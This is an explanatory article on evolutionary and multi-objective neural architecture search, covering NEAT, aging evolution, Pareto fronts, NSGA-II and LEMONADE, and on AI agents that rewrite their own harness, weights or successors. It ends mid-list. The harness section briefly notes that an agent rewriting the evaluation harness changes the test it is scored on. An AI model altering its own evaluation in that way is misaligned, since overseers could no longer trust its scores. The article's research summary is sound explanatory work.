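# Evolutionary and multi-objective optimisation of an AI system's own architecture

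## What counts as a system's own architecture

Evolutionary search makes altered copies of an existing design, tests each copy, and makes the next round of copies from those that did best. Multi-objective optimisation covers the common case in which a designer wants a system that is accurate and also fast, small or cheap to run. Researchers have used evolutionary search to design neural networks since the late 1980s. Since about 2024 they have also applied it to the programs that surround a language model and let it act on files and other software, and in some of those projects the system redesigns itself. Whether such a system has changed its own architecture depends on what "architecture" includes and on who made the change, and researchers differ on both.

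### Networks, training and cost

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through a series of layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs followed by a fixed step such as replacing negative values with zero. The constants in those sums are called weights. A layer of this kind with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Other kinds of layer include the convolution, which slides one small set of weights across the whole image.

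Training sets a network's weights. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The network estimates the answer for an example whose correct answer is known, and a loss function expresses the gap between the two as a single number. An algorithm then works backwards through the layers, adjusting each weight to lower the loss. After enough rounds, the network may do very well on the training examples but fail on new ones because it has fitted the noise along with the signal. This is called overfitting, and it is why developers keep some test data out of training.

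Neural architecture search, which means choosing a network's architecture by an automatic procedure instead of by hand, needs a further portion of data. Suppose a search compares a thousand networks and keeps the best. Some network will come out on top partly by luck on the examples used for the comparison, so its score there flatters it. The usual remedy is to fit the weights on training data, compare the architectures on separate validation data, and save the test data for the winner. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of the field, write the search problem as

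$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \operatorname{argmin}_{w} \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the search space, the set of designs the search can produce; $a$ is one of those designs; $w$ is its weights; and the two $\mathcal{L}$s are the losses on training and validation data. The right-hand part is ordinary training, which finds the weights with the lowest training loss for a given architecture. The left-hand part picks the architecture whose trained version has the lowest validation loss. *Neural Architecture Search for Dense Prediction Tasks in Computer Vision* (2022) calls this nesting of one problem inside another "bi-level". The nesting makes the search compute-intensive, since comparing a thousand candidates exactly takes a thousand training runs.

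Running a finished network also takes computation and time. Engineers count the arithmetic operations per run (about a million multiplications for the layer above) or measure latency, the time from input to output on a given device. A deep, narrow network may be slower than a shallow, wide one with the same operation count, because a chip can do many operations at once but has to wait for those that depend on one another. Ordinarily, adding layers changes both measures, while changing the values of the weights changes neither.

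### Language models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text as input and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It can be trained without hand-labelled answers because the text itself supplies the correct next token. To write a reply, ordinary software picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The model alone cannot open files or keep memory between calls.

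An agent acts, observes the result and adapts. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent built on a large language model (LLM) with the formula "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The harness is the code around the model that gives it tools, memory, prompts and a working procedure. In a simplified programming example, the harness sends the model a text containing standing instructions, the task and a list of available tools. The model's reply contains a request, such as to open a file. The harness opens the file, appends its contents to the text and calls the model again, repeating this process until the tests pass or the budget runs out.

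De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets four conditions for a harness: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters and leaves the model's context (the text it sees at each call); and at least one control, such as a check or a limit, that does not depend on the model following instructions. The system needs the loop to continue past a single answer, and people need the controls to tell whether it did what it claims to have done. De Macedo also warns that in an older use, "harness" means the code that runs a system against a set of test tasks and records the score. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and the difference matters here because an agent that rewrites its own harness changes itself, while rewriting the evaluation harness changes the test it is scored on.

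### The narrow and the wide sense

In the narrow sense, architecture is the structure of the network. *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey by Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), describes this structure by the number of layers, the operation each layer performs, the settings of that operation (such as the number and size of a convolution's filters), and the connections between layers. This sense excludes training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves a weight.

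Architecture search is not very clearly separated from hyperparameter tuning, the general term for adjusting settings that training does not learn. Some evolutionary searches mutate the learning rate together with the layers. White and colleagues concede that a search over depth and width alone, with the pattern of connections held fixed, might be better called hyperparameter tuning.

The wide sense takes in the harness too. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent at time $t$ as a pair

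$$\mathcal{A}_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the weights of the model and $\Sigma_t$ the harness, for which they prefer the word "scaffold". (The script $\mathcal{A}$ is now an agent, no longer a search space.) The harness consists of prompts $p_t$, memory mechanisms $m_t$, tools $\mathcal{T}_t$ and control logic $g_t$. They leave out a further item, the working state of the current task: intermediate plans, the conversation so far, whatever disappears when the task ends. It can affect behaviour a great deal, but it does not last, and so they do not count it as architecture. Architecture in the wide sense is then the network's structure plus $\Sigma_t$. The weights stay outside it in both senses.

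Counting a harness as architecture arguably stretches the word too far. De Macedo insists that a harness is engineering around the model, not a modification of it. The argument for the wide sense is that the same weights in a different harness make a different agent. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, how the system recovers from failures and when it may stop. These are structural decisions made before the agent starts work, just as a network's layers are in place before training. But the wide sense makes it much easier to claim that an AI system has redesigned its own architecture, so readers need to know which sense such a claim relies on.

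### Who designs what

In most architecture search, an outside algorithm designs a network. The algorithm proposes a structure, some procedure trains and scores it, and the score guides the next proposal. The proposals may come from evolution, random sampling, a statistical model of which designs look promising, or other methods. The network has no access to the search and does none of the redesign. Most of the results in the surveys by Elsken and colleagues and White and colleagues are of this kind, so they are evidence about automated design rather than about a system's ability to improve itself.

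Sometimes a model proposes the designs. In the best-known early case, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained a small network to write a string encoding another network's structure, and rewarded it according to how well that other network performed. The small network got better at proposing designs but never proposed a replacement for itself, and one could fairly call it a component of an outside algorithm. It is more natural to say that a model proposes the designs when the proposer is a general language model, which may write designs for networks unlike itself or for its own successor. Meta Agent Search does something similar with harnesses. As *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) explains, one agent invents programs for other agents, which need not improve themselves.

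In self-editing, a system edits the program that it is running as. SICA, a coding agent that Robeyns and colleagues presented in 2025, uses basic file-editing tools to change its own codebase. Such an agent usually edits source files that the next version starts from, rather than altering itself while it runs. The editing also tends to happen inside a larger procedure that the agent cannot change. In the best-known example, the Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), human-written code keeps the archive of earlier versions and chooses which of them to build on. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a later system that can also edit its method of making changes, but the procedures for choosing parent versions and evaluating new ones stayed fixed in the experiments.

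In most published examples of self-editing, the underlying model's weights stay frozen. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) writes successive versions as $(\theta, \Sigma_t)$, where the harness $\Sigma_t$, a repository of source code, has a time index and the weights $\theta$ do not. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), itself an exception, also observes that self-improving systems have mostly rewritten what surrounds the model. An agent that changes only its harness may still get much better at its work.

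### Hard cases

Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained network on new data, changes the network's weights but not its layers, its connections or the harness. The architecture therefore stays the same in both senses, however differently the system behaves afterwards. When engineers choose the data and start the run, the system has not made the change itself either.

A system can modify its own weights, a deeper change than editing its harness, without changing its architecture. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a language model compares its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) on problems it got right and problems it got wrong, then writes a program that removes the contrasting direction from one of its layers. If the edited model solves more held-out problems, the procedure keeps the edit, and the edited model writes the next one. *Self-Upgrading Embodied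 Agents* applies the method to an agent acting in an environment; of four model sizes, only the one with 27 billion weights found an edit that held up. Removing a direction takes away something the layer could do before, a bit like cutting a connection, but the layer keeps its shape and its place in the network, and the number of operations per run stays the same.

Editing a prompt does not change the network, so it is not a change of architecture in the narrow sense. In the wide sense, it is one if the edit lasts. A user's question is a temporary input, but the standing instructions that the harness loads at the start of every task belong to $\Sigma_t$. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) lists them among a harness's parts. Adding a sentence that tells the model to run the tests before answering adds a step to every later task, much as a line of code would. The change is the system's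 own if the agent rewrote the instructions from which its next run will start, but not if a separate optimiser or a person rewrote them.

The same list includes the choice of the underlying model, which shows how much the wide sense covers. If that choice is a setting in the harness, an agent could replace its whole network by editing one line of a configuration file, without having designed any part of the new one.

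Adding a file-editing tool is a clearer case. The network's structure stays the same, but the harness gains a component that lets the agent do more, so the architecture changes only in the wide sense. Whether this counts as the agent's own change again depends on who added the tool. If a developer supplied it, the agent didn't change itself, and using the tool afterwards to fix someone else's program doesn't change the agent either. If the agent wrote the tool into its own code, the change is its own. Because the agent changes itself by editing files, a better file editor may also help it make the next change.

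The hardest case is a model that writes the training code of its successor. The successor has a new architecture in the narrow sense if the code specifies different layers or connections, but not if it alters only the learning rate or the mix of training data. Either way, the model that wrote the code keeps its own structure and weights, and the training run produces a separate network. The new architecture is therefore the system's own only if "the system" means the line of versions that a laboratory develops and puts to the same use, rather than a particular network. That reading is reasonable if the successor takes over the earlier model's work, including the design of later versions. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but leave this to future work because training a large model takes so much computation.

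### A short lineage

The idea of a machine that designs its successors predates any method for building one. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion", with each generation producing a more capable one, but as Ren and colleagues point out, he offered no algorithm. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO modified its own problem-solving rules, but it relied heavily on its user to judge the results and prune the bad ones.

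Research on network design developed separately from research on programs that rewrite themselves. In 1989 Miller and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, an early form of evolutionary search, to propose network architectures and conventional training to set their weights. Elsken and colleagues know of no earlier evolutionary method for designing neural networks. In 2002 Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published NEAT, which grows a network's structure by evolution. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, belongs to the research on self-rewriting programs. It is a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward.

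Few researchers worked on architecture search until Zoph and Le released their work in 2016. Their search ran on 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks and produced competitive results on standard tests of image classification and language modelling. White and colleagues, citing Deng and Lindauer, report that more than 1,000 new papers on architecture search appeared in about the two years before their survey.

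The two lines of work merged once language models could write usable code. In 2024 Yin and colleagues presented a system that both solved tasks and repeatedly modified itself. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine followed in 2025. The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after Schmidhuber's machine but drops the requirement of proof, which Zhang and colleagues consider impossible to meet in practice. Instead, it tests each rewritten agent on programming tasks.

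## How evolutionary search designs a network

An evolutionary search works on written descriptions of networks. It needs a format for the descriptions, ways of altering them, a score for the network each one produces, and a rule for choosing which designs to build on. Nobody has to understand why one network outperforms another, so most of the human judgement goes into the format and the score.

### Encodings and operators

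The description is an encoding, or genotype, and the network that software builds from it is the phenotype. *Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary NAS for Multiclass Classification* (2025) uses a compact encoding that represents a network as a chain of cells and each cell as three whole numbers, which count its blocks of types A, B and C. The list (0,3,0), (1,3,0) stands for a network with three B blocks in its first cell, and one A and three B blocks in its second. The encoding also limits the search space, because it can't describe a network with a fourth type of block.

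*Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002), which introduced NEAT, distinguishes direct encodings, which list every node and connection, from indirect encodings, which give rules for building them. The simplest direct encoding is a table with one entry per possible connection. Its size grows with the square of the number of nodes, and the designer must fix the maximum number of nodes in advance. An indirect encoding can be much shorter because one rule may apply in many places, but it may steer the search towards certain structures in ways that are hard to foresee.

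The population is the set of designs the search currently keeps. Each design has a fitness, the measured score used to choose which designs to build on. In architecture search, fitness is usually accuracy on validation data after training. Two operators, mutation and crossover, produce new designs. Mutation changes one existing design. With the number lists above, it might change a single number or give every number a small chance of changing. Crossover combines two designs, for example by copying each entry from one parent or the other with equal probability.

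Selection uses fitness scores to decide which designs become parents or survive to the next round. *Evaluating a Novel Neuroevolution and Neural Architecture Search System* (2025) describes two common ways to choose parents. Tournament selection draws a few designs at random and takes the fittest, while roulette-wheel selection gives each design a chance in proportion to its fitness. Many searches add elitism, which copies the best designs unchanged into the next round so that a harmful mutation cannot remove them. A search can also use fitness only to decide which designs survive. *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search with Dual Contrastive Learning* (2025) draws parents uniformly at random, then ranks parents and offspring together by predicted fitness and keeps only the top of the list.

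### Why crossover is hard

A network might have three hidden nodes, A, B and C, which sit between its inputs and outputs and do different parts of the job. The order in which the encoding lists them doesn't affect what the network computes, so [A, B, C] and [C, B, A] describe equivalent networks. If these are the parents, and crossover takes the first entry from the second parent and the rest from the first, the child is [C, B, C]. It has two copies of C and no A, although both parents had all three nodes. A network with $n$ hidden nodes has $n!$ equivalent orderings, which is 6 for three nodes and more than 3.6 million for ten. Researchers call this the permutation problem, or the competing conventions problem.

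Crossover is harder when the parent networks have different shapes, because the fifth entry in one description may have no counterpart in the other. One solution is to match parts by position. *A Transformer-based Neural Architecture Search Method* (2025) crosses networks with unequal numbers of blocks by pairing the blocks in order and leaving the longer parent's extra blocks in place. The child is always a valid network, but two blocks in the same position may perform different functions.

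NEAT matches parts by ancestry. It encodes a network as a list of connection genes. Each gene records where a connection starts and ends, its weight, whether it is switched on, and an innovation number. Whenever a mutation creates a new connection, a global counter goes up by one and the new gene permanently takes that number. Two genes with the same number therefore descend from the same original mutation.

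Suppose one parent has genes 1 to 5 and gene 8, and the other has genes 1 to 7, 9 and 10. Genes 1 to 5 match, and the child takes each of them from either parent at random. The unmatched genes come from the fitter parent. If the second parent is fitter, the child has genes 1 to 7, 9 and 10, and the connections still fit together. Tracking genes by number takes little computation, but NEAT gives identical mutations the same number only if they occur in the same generation, so it treats a structure that arises in two different generations as two different structures.

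Matching genes does not help a new structure survive. A new node or connection usually lowers a network's score at first because its weights have not yet adjusted. (NEAT evolves the weights along with the structure, so there is no separate training to adjust them.) When a mutation inserts a node into an existing connection, NEAT gives the incoming half a weight of 1 and the outgoing half the old weight, which keeps the disturbance small. It also divides the population into species, so that networks compete mainly with others like themselves. The distance between two networks is

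$$\delta = \frac{c_1 E}{N} + \frac{c_2 D}{N} + c_3 \overline{W}$$

where $D$ counts the unmatched genes that fall within the range of the other parent's numbers, $E$ counts those beyond it, $\overline{W}$ is the average weight difference between matching genes, and $N$ is the number of genes in the larger network (or simply 1 when both are small). The constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ set the importance of each term. In most of their experiments Stanley and Miikkulainen set the first two to 1 and put networks more than 3 apart into different species. The two parents above have five unmatched genes, so they would belong to different species and would hardly ever mate.

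NEAT divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species. Each species then receives offspring in proportion to the sum of these adjusted values, which equals its average fitness. A species of 40 networks averaging 80 points and a species of 10 averaging 60 get offspring in the ratio 80 to 60, so the larger species cannot crowd out the smaller one through size alone.

The third part of NEAT is that every network starts with no hidden nodes and its inputs connected directly to its outputs. Structure accumulates only where it raises fitness, so the search adjusts just a few weights in its early generations.

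Stanley and Miikkulainen removed parts of their method one at a time to find out which mattered. They tested each version on a simulated task in which a network pushes a cart back and forth to keep two hinged poles upright.

| Version | Average networks tested before success | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0% |
| Without crossover | 5,557 | 0% |
| Starting from random structures | 23,033 | 5% |
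| Without species (random start) | 25,600 | 25% |
| Without growth (fixed structure) | 30,239 | 80% |

The averages leave out failed runs, so they understate the damage in the last three rows. Crossover helped, but much less than species or growth from small networks. The scale was also very small, with at most four hidden nodes in full NEAT's solutions to this task.

Later work on architecture search mostly dropped crossover, and *Shortest Edit Path Crossover* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2022) reports that almost all recent evolutionary methods use only mutation. It also notes that NEAT's markings can't be applied directly to arbitrary networks, because these have no recorded ancestry. The paper's method finds the shortest list of edits that turns one parent into the other, then applies a random half of them to the first parent. Two orderings of the same network are zero edits apart, so crossing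 them changes nothing. Finding the shortest list exactly takes a great deal of computation for large networks. But in the paper's analysis, which assumes that designs fewer edits apart tend to have closer scores, the method kept its advantage with errors of 30% in the measured distance. It also beat mutation, ordinary crossover and reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks.

### Aging evolution

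The best-known modern algorithm uses only mutation. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) applied it to a search space that other Google researchers had built for searches using reinforcement learning. Every network in this space is a stack of small modules called cells. Normal cells keep the size of the image, and reduction cells shrink it. All normal cells in a network share one design and all reduction cells share another, so the search has to design only two cells, however deep the network is.

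Each cell receives the outputs of the previous two cells and makes five combinations. Each combination takes two of the results available so far, applies an operation to each and adds the outcomes. The first combination has two results to choose from, the second has three, and so on up to six. The eight possible operations include several convolutions, two kinds of pooling (which summarises each small patch of an image by its average or maximum) and an identity operation that changes nothing. These choices give about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ descriptions of a cell and $3 \times 10^{29}$ pairs of cells, many of them duplicates. People, rather than the search, set the number of cells and the number of filters in each convolution.

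The algorithm has two main settings, the population size $P$ and the sample size $S$:

1. Build $P$ random architectures, train each one and record its validation accuracy. Put them all in the population, and also in a history that never loses an entry.
2. Draw $S$ models at random from the population, returning each before drawing the next.
3. Take the most accurate model in the sample as the parent.
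4. Copy the parent's architecture and mutate it. One kind of mutation picks an input of one combination and connects it to a different earlier result; the other replaces one operation with a random choice from the list. With probability 5%, the copy stays unchanged.
5. Train the child and record its validation accuracy.
6. Add the child to the population and the history, and discard the oldest member of the population, however accurate it is.
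7. Repeat from step 2 until the history reaches a set size, then return the most accurate model in it.

In the main experiments $P$ was 100 and $S$ was 25. On any single draw the best model has a 1% chance of coming up, so it appears somewhere in a sample of 25 with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{25} \approx 0.22$$

The best model in the population becomes a parent whenever it appears in the sample. A model stays in the population for 100 cycles, so one that remained the best throughout would become a parent about 22 times. The tenth-best model becomes a parent only when the sample contains it and none of the nine above it, which happens about 2% of the time. Together, the ten best models supply about 93% of all parents.

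With $S=1$ there is no competition, and every model produces about one child on average, regardless of quality. Real and colleagues call this a type of random search. With $S=50$ the best model wins about 39% of samples, so the population gathers around it more quickly and the search is less likely to find better models that differ more from it. Real and colleagues tried five combinations of population size and $S$, and found that a population of 100 with $S=25$ worked best.

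Aging evolution discards the oldest model, whereas the usual version of tournament selection discards the worst model in the sample. Discarding by age limits the effect of noise in training. The same architecture, trained twice from different random starting weights, gets slightly different scores. Suppose an architecture that usually reaches 90% gets 92% in one lucky run, and that this is the highest score in the population. If only poor models are discarded, it may stay for most of a run of 20,000 models and become a parent thousands of times. Under aging evolution it is removed after 100 cycles, by which time it will have had about 22 children. On average, one of these is an exact copy, which has to be trained again and will probably score close to 90%. The others are small variations, which also have to be trained and scored. An architecture can therefore last only if it is passed from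 parent to child and scores well each time it is trained.

Real and colleagues present this explanation as a conjecture. They tested it on an artificial problem without networks, where each design was a string of zeros and ones and its score was the share of zeros plus a little random noise. Aging evolution did as well as the standard version on short strings and better on long ones. In small experiments with real networks, it reached significantly higher accuracy in four of five combinations of dataset and search space; the exception was a set of very short runs. The case for aging is fairly good, although the artificial problem shows only that the proposed mechanism is plausible. Aging also doesn't protect the last step of the algorithm, which picks from the full history and so may still pick a lucky model. In the main experiments, the team retrained the 20 best models from each run at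 a larger size.

### The experiment of 2018

The main comparison used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, with the same code for building, training and scoring the networks. Each run tested 20,000 models and used 450 graphics processors for about seven days, or nearly four processor-hours per model. The processors shared one population, and each began its next cycle without waiting for the others to finish.

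Evolution found accurate models sooner than reinforcement learning did, but by the end the two had similar accuracy, and both were ahead of random search. Later researchers questioned how much better than random search such methods are. The evolved networks also needed fewer arithmetic operations than those from reinforcement learning, although reducing operations was not a goal of the search. Real and colleagues suggest that faster networks finish training earlier and so produce children sooner, but they did not test this.

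They named the evolved architecture with the highest validation accuracy AmoebaNet-A, enlarged it by hand and trained it on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. With 87 million weights, it classified 82.8% of test images correctly. NASNet-A, which came from reinforcement learning in the same search space, had reached 82.7% at about the same size, and the best hand-designed network in their comparison had reached 81.5%. Enlarged to 469 million weights, AmoebaNet-A reached 83.9%, a record at the time and the first time an evolved image classifier had beaten hand-designed ones. The extra 1.1 points came from enlarging the network rather than from further search. Before the paper was finalised, two members of the team and other colleagues enlarged the same architecture further and reached 84.3%.

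The algorithm is still in use. Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations*, used it to design small language models from basic operations such as additions and matrix multiplications, instead of ready-made layers. They tested 1,000 candidates per search, training each for about a quarter of the normal time, and made a fifth of all candidates new random designs to keep the population varied. They compared designs by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. On a small collection of Shakespeare's plays, the designs found from scratch averaged 6.11, against 6.14 for a standard design modelled on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Starting the search from the GPT-2 design lowered perplexity to 5.66. On a harder set of children's stories, designs from scratch reached only 18.36, against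 9.00 for the GPT-2 design, and starting from GPT-2 gave no improvement. Woehrle and colleagues describe their evolutionary process as rather crude and suspect that a more sophisticated one would do better.

Özçelik and Efe (2026) reviewed 164 studies of evolutionary architecture search and found that the number published per year grew 6.6-fold between 2020 and 2024.

### What information each method uses

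Gradient descent, the usual way to train weights, gets the most information from each test. It computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, so one pass through a network with a million weights shows which way to adjust each of them. But it requires a quantity that can change by small amounts. A connection in a cell carries either a convolution or a pooling operation, so the choice between them has no slope. Some search methods create one by training a single large network that contains all the options at once. Qiu and Miikkulainen note that these methods work only in small cell-based search spaces and only for objectives that have a slope.

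Random search uses the least information. It samples each design independently of all earlier ones and uses the scores only at the end, to select the best design.

Evolutionary search uses the scores to decide where to look next. Tournament selection uses only their order, so a model at 94.1% beats one at 94.0% just as surely as one at 80%. The designs still in the population hold what the search has found so far. Because the mutations are random, Real and colleagues describe the method as "random search plus selection". In more recent systems, a language model proposes the mutations, and its training gives it some idea of what might work. Selection improves on random search only if designs close to a good one also tend to be good. Qiu and Miikkulainen cite several studies of standard search spaces in which accuracy changed gradually from one small edit to the next.

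Reinforcement learning also works from the scores, but it uses their size and keeps no population. It maintains a probability for each design choice, often by means of a second network, the controller, and samples complete designs from those probabilities. After a test it adjusts them in the direction

$$\sum_i \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a_i) \, (R - b)$$

where the $a_i$ are the choices that made up the design, $\theta$ is the controller's adjustable numbers, $R$ is the score and $b$ is a baseline such as the average of recent scores. A design that beats the baseline makes all of its choices more likely, by more if it wins by more. Some of those choices will have contributed nothing, and it takes many samples to separate them from the ones that helped. The formula does contain a slope, but it is the slope of the controller's own probabilities. Like evolution, the method has no direct information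 about how a change in the design would change the accuracy, and it has to train another network to find out.

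## Searching for several goals at once

Tournament selection compares two designs and keeps the better one. If accuracy is the only goal, the better design is the more accurate one. But if one network is more accurate and the other is faster, the choice depends on how much accuracy someone is willing to give up to save a millisecond. A multi-objective search postpones that choice by looking for a set of good compromises, from which a person later picks one.

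### Dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose a search has tested six networks and measured two things about each, latency and the percentage of images it misclassifies.

| Design | Latency (ms) | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 6.0 |
| B | 40 | 5.0 |
| C | 50 | 4.8 |
| D | 60 | 4.0 |
| E | 70 | 4.5 |
| F | 100 | 3.5 |

D is both faster and more accurate than E, so nobody who cares only about these two measures has a reason to choose E. To put this generally, let $f_1, \dots, f_m$ be the objectives, all to be minimised. A design $x$ Pareto-dominates a design $y$ if

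$$f_i(x) \le f_i(y) \ \text{for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad f_j(x) < f_j(y) \ \text{for at least one } j$$

The Pareto front consists of the designs that no other known design dominates. In the table, D dominates only E and the other designs dominate none, so the front is A, B, C, D and F. From A to F, each design on the front is more accurate than the one before but takes more time.

A network can be on the front without being useful. A seventh network with a latency of 1,000 ms and an error of 3.4% would join the front, though few people would want it. The front can also change as new designs are found. For example, a design with a latency of 45 ms and an error of 4.0% would dominate C, D and E.

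### Weighted sums and the designs they miss

The traditional alternative is to combine the objectives into one number and minimise that. In the example the number could be

$$\text{latency} + \lambda \times \text{error}$$

where $\lambda$ is how many milliseconds the designer would give up to remove one percentage point of error. With $\lambda$ below 10 the best design is A. Between 10 and 20 it is B, between 20 and 80 it is D, and above 80 it is F.

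C never has the best score for any positive $\lambda$. The average of B and D is a latency of 50 ms and an error of 4.5%. C has the same latency and a higher error, so its score is worse than the average of B's and D's scores, and either B or D must score at least as well as that average. On a graph, C lies above the straight line from B to D. C is still the right choice for an application that allows at most 50 ms, since A and B make more errors and D is too slow, but repeating the search with other weights would not find it.

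Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, recommend non-linear formulas for fronts with dents of this kind. One such formula scales each design's distance from the best known value on each objective and minimises the larger result. If 15 ms counts as much as one percentage point of error, the score is the larger of latency − 30 and 15 × (error − 3.5). C scores 20, B 22.5 and D 30, so C wins. But somebody still has to choose the scale before the search starts, and each run still returns one design.

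Searching for the front directly also changes which networks improve. Miikkulainen's lecture slides, *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search* (2026), compare two searches for networks that detect toxic comments. Searching for accuracy alone mainly improved the largest networks, while searching for both accuracy and small size improved networks along the whole range and found much smaller ones.

### Hypervolume

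To compare two searches, or to tell whether one search is still making progress, researchers need a score for a whole front. The usual one is the hypervolume. It requires a reference point that is worse than every design of interest, say 120 ms and 8% error. Each design dominates the rectangle between itself and that point, and the hypervolume is the area that all the rectangles cover together, counting overlaps once. Cutting the area into vertical strips, one for each step in latency, gives

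$$10(8-6.0) + 10(8-5.0) + 10(8-4.8) + 40(8-4.0) + 20(8-3.5) = 332$$

E adds no area, because its rectangle lies inside D's. C adds an area of only 2, a strip 10 ms wide and 0.2 points high. With three objectives, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume.

Hypervolume's main attraction is that it agrees with dominance. If every design in one set is dominated by some design in another, the second set has the larger hypervolume. The measure's weakness is that somebody has to pick the reference point, and this choice can change which designs look valuable. F adds 10 to the total here, but it would add 50 if the reference point were at 200 ms.

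### NSGA-II

The standard algorithm for finding fronts is NSGA-II, which Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) introduced in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*. It keeps a population of $N$ designs and repeats the following cycle:

1. Produce $N$ children from the current population by selection, crossover and mutation, and test them.
2. Put parents and children into one pool of $2N$.
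3. Sort the pool into fronts. The first front contains the designs that nothing in the pool dominates, the second contains those that nothing dominates once the first front is gone, and so on.
4. Fill the next population with whole fronts, best first, until one no longer fits.
5. From that front, take the designs with the most empty space around them until the population is full.

For step 3, the algorithm counts how many designs dominate each design and lists the designs it dominates. Designs with a count of zero form the first front. The algorithm then goes through the lists of the first-front designs and subtracts one from the count of each design listed. Those that reach zero form the second front. In the example, only D dominates E, so E's count starts at one and falls to zero when the algorithm processes D. With this method, the worst-case sorting time grows with the square of the population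 size, where it previously grew with the cube. The saving matters little in architecture search, because training a single network takes far longer than sorting a population.

Step 5 measures empty space by the crowding distance. For each objective, the algorithm sorts the front by that objective, takes the gap between a design's two neighbours and divides it by the range of the whole front. The crowding distance is the sum of these shares. The designs at the two ends get an infinite distance, so that the front keeps its full width. In the example, latency on the front ranges over 70 ms and error over 2.5 points, which gives

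$$d_B = \tfrac{50-30}{70} + \tfrac{6.0-4.8}{2.5} \approx 0.77, \quad d_C = \tfrac{60-40}{70} + \tfrac{5.0-4.0}{2.5} \approx 0.69, \quad d_D = \tfrac{100-50}{70} + \tfrac{4.8-3.5}{2.5} \approx 1.23$$

If $N$ is 3 and the pool is the six designs, the first front alone has too many members. NSGA-II keeps A and F because they are the ends of the front, gives D the last place, and discards B, C and E. It uses the same two criteria to choose parents. It draws two designs and picks the one from the better front, or the one with the larger crowding distance if both are from the same front.

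Removing several designs at once can leave a gap, because two close neighbours may lower each other's scores and both be removed. A later variant removes one design at a time and updates the distances of its neighbours. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, cite a proof that this variant approximates the front better on a simple two-objective problem.

Deb and colleagues compared NSGA-II with two other algorithms that preserve good designs. On most of their test problems, NSGA-II spread its designs more widely and came closer to the true front. The objectives in those problems had exact formulas, whereas trained networks have noisy scores. NSGA-II has no age limit like the one in aging evolution, so a network that reached the front through one lucky training run can stay there until other networks dominate it or crowd it out.

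### LEMONADE

NSGA-II treats all objectives alike, but in architecture search some take much longer to evaluate than others. Counting a network's weights takes almost no time, while measuring its error requires training it first. *Efficient Multi-Objective Neural Architecture Search via Lamarckian Evolution* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) introduced LEMONADE, an algorithm built around this difference.

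Its population is simply the current Pareto front, with no fixed size. In each generation LEMONADE estimates how densely the population fills each region of the cheap objectives, for instance how many of its networks have around a million weights. It then picks parents with probability

$$p(N) = \frac{c}{\hat{p}\big(f_{\text{cheap}}(N)\big)}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the estimated density at network $N$ and $c$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A network in a region four times as crowded is a quarter as likely to become a parent. The parents produce many more children than the algorithm can afford to train. LEMONADE computes the cheap objectives of all of them and applies the same rule again, so that children in sparse regions are the most likely to go on to training. After training, it merges the children with the population and keeps whatever nothing dominates. The screening steers effort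 towards gaps in the front; it contains no guess about which children will be accurate. Other methods add such a guess by training a predictor of accuracy or of dominance.

The second saving is that children inherit their parents' trained weights. The word "Lamarckian" refers to the idea, wrong for animals but easy to arrange in software, that offspring inherit skills their parents acquired during life. For this to work, a mutation must change the structure without destroying what the network has learned. A network morphism is a change that leaves the output exactly the same for every input:

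$$N^{w}(x) = (TN)^{\tilde{w}}(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

Here $T$ is the mutation, $w$ is the parent's weights and $\tilde{w}$ is the child's. LEMONADE uses three changes of this kind:

- It can insert a convolution whose starting weights pass the input through untouched. The usual step of replacing negative values with zero follows, and since the layer before has already done that, doing it again has no effect.
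- It can give a layer more filters and set the next layer's weights for them to zero, so that the new filters have no influence at first.
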